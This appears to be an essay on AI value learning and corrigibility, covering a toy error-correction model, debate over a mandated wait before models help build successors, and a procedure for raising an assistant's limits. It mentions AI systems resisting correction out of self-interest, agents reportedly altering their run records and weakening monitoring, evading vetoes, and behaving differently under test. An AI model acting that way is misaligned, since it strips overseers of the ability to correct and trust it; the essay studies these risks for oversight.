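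The post sets out the argument in 23 steps, from the AI's point of view. The AI knows that it is fallible and that its makers were too. It is also one of the first systems of its kind, so its design almost certainly contains mistakes, some of which may affect how it ranks outcomes. Its purpose is to do what its makers would have wanted if they had been more capable, so it ought to correct these mistakes.

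An AI can't use its present values to decide whether to replace them, because any consistent set of values ranks highest by its own standard. Judging by the proposed values would just as predictably favor the change. The AI therefore has to gather evidence about which set is closer to what people want. Since a bad change could be catastrophic, it should work with people and let them shut it down if they think something has gone wrong.

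The argument works only if the AI is willing to change its values and cares what people want. It must also be good enough at research for its changes to bring it closer to human values overall. According to the post, self-interest is an obvious way to fall outside the basin. Language models learn from text written by people, who evolved to look after themselves. A model with a little self-interest might accept that this is a design flaw and let people remove it, but a model with a lot might understand the argument perfectly and ignore it.

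A commenter made a similar objection to the step about purpose. A thing's purpose can mean the reason somebody made it or the goal it pursues, and an AI may know the reason without adopting it as a goal. It could notice that its makers had given it the wrong goal and pursue that goal anyway. The post's author agreed that the hard part is getting a system to act on its makers' purpose. The argument therefore assumes that developers have partly succeeded in making the system care about people, and covers only how the system might correct the remaining errors.

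A toy calculation shows why good intentions are not enough. Let *e* be the size of the learner's error about human values, and suppose that each round of self-correction changes it to

e′ = 5e² + c

where *c* is the error that wrong assumptions about people add in each round. If *c* is 0, the edge of the basin is at 0.2. A learner that starts with an error of 0.1 moves to 0.05 and then 0.0125, while one that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.45 and then 1.01. If *c* is 0.03, the edge moves in to about 0.16, and even a learner inside it never gets below an error of about 0.04. If *c* is above 0.05, the basin disappears.

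In reply to a comment, the author says that value learning will converge as long as its starting assumptions are not completely wrong. This is too optimistic, given Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot reveal which of people's choices are mistakes. An assistant that assumes Anna always chooses rationally will find more evidence every day that she wants cake. A more capable assistant with the same assumption would go through the rounds of correction faster but reach the same conclusion.

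Evidence about real systems is mixed. When questioned for the post, GPT-4 reproduced most of the reasoning about purpose. It also recognized that a change might be good by the new values and bad by the old ones, or the reverse, but not that it would always be bad by the old ones. Newer models can probably follow the whole argument, but they don't always act on it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring. The post also accepts that a learner's deference may fade once it has learned enough.

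A developer should raise a limit only after the system has shown that it can correct itself at its current level. For example, the developer could secretly give the assistant a wrong belief about the family's tastes and see whether it finds the error, reports it and lets people fix it.

### Competition and the proposed wait

A developer who waits for this kind of evidence may fall behind one who doesn't. How much this matters depends on the product. Once an assistant plans good dinners, a much stronger one may plan only slightly better ones, so the family has little reason to switch. At the frontier of AI research, a stronger system can help build the next one, so a company that delays could lose its lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was postponing the training of its next model.

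In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks Congress to make some of the waiting compulsory through a speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors. A newly trained model that advanced the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before contributing to research on more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The delay, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would give people time to study each model before it helped to make the next.

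Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the 14 days, staff can still use the new model for safety work. This exemption fits Carlsmith's idea, since the new model can strengthen safety research before it speeds up anything else. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

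The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using older models. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. In 14 days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 18 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they would lose half the waiting period.

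Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would allow 84 days of study in total, which is very little if each new generation might behave in ways its predecessor did not.

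The length of the wait also matters less than whether it ends with a test, because a wait without one only postpones the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits and testing but questions whether they would have any real effect. A company could write its risk reports to satisfy the rules without taking them seriously. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that point.

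Others object to giving governments this power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks that rules aimed only at the leading laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. These are good reasons to publish the criteria for extending a wait and to let people outside the leading companies help write them.

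International competition is the hardest obstacle. Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, while Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution. Governments were unreceptive to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Limits that depend on every country's agreement may therefore take years. A company can still use the lead it has. Amodei considers even six weeks substantial when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

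### A procedure for raising a limit

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the checkpoints that Amodei also suggested in his September essay. A model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. A developer can apply the same idea to a single value learner. It is best to write down the conditions for raising the limit before anyone wants to raise it, because weak evidence looks stronger once a competitor releases a new product.

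The developer should first check whether the limit is holding the system back. The assistant can draw up plans under the higher limit without carrying them out, and the family can rate them. If the ratings don't improve, the problem is probably the data or the assumptions about people, and raising the limit would add risk without any benefit.

If the ratings improve, the developer needs evidence that expected harm won't rise. Suppose the assistant has a spending cap of $150 a week, and in one week out of 200 it wastes the whole amount. The expected loss is 75 cents a week. If the cap rises to $300, the assistant must make this mistake in no more than one week out of 400 to keep the expected loss from rising. To be 95% confident of that, the developer needs about 1,200 weeks of plans without such a mistake, which 100 families could supply in 12 weeks.

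The capability sweep must also cover the new level and at least one above it, with the full safety margin. The assistant should still accept vetoes it disagrees with, including when it shows no sign of suspecting a test. If it accepts them only when it suspects a test, the developer should leave the limit where it is.

The size of the step depends on the worst result people could recover from. A family might cope with losing $300 but not $3,000. The developer should change one limit at a time and not go beyond the levels the sweep covered. Small steps make it easier to tell what caused a change in behaviour and to undo it, but they don't guarantee that the change will be small.

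Some steps are harder to undo than others. A developer can reduce a search from 1,000 menus back to 100 in seconds, and the bank can restore an old spending cap. Removing knowledge the system has learned is much harder, and may mean returning to an older copy and losing everything it has learned since. Adding knowledge should therefore require stronger evidence than enlarging a search. If either would be enough, the developer should try the larger search first.

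After each step, the developer has to wait long enough for problems to appear. If a fault appears once in 1,000 household-weeks, a two-week trial with 100 families has only an 18% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 household-weeks, or two weeks with 1,500 families. The wait should therefore depend on the number of observations as well as the number of days. For harms that nobody should risk even once, such as serving nuts to the allergic child, the assistant should propose orders during this period and a person should check them.

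The developer should also decide in advance what will reverse the step:

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A single serious mistake, such as ordering nuts | Restore the old limit for every family, then investigate |
| The proxy reward rises while the family's ratings fall | Return to the last search size at which both rose |
| The assistant evades a veto or tampers with the complaints button | Withdraw its ability to act and repeat the tests of deference |
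| A new prompt or tool takes a test copy past the safety margin | Lower the limit until the margin is restored |
| Behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use | Disregard the affected test results and restore the old limit |
| The supplier changes the underlying model | Treat it as a new system and repeat the sweep |

Anyone who runs the system should be able to restore the old limit immediately after a warning, without first proving that the warning is real. Raising the limit again should require the agreement of someone who doesn't profit from the increase. If the warning turns out to be false, the family loses a few weeks of better menus.
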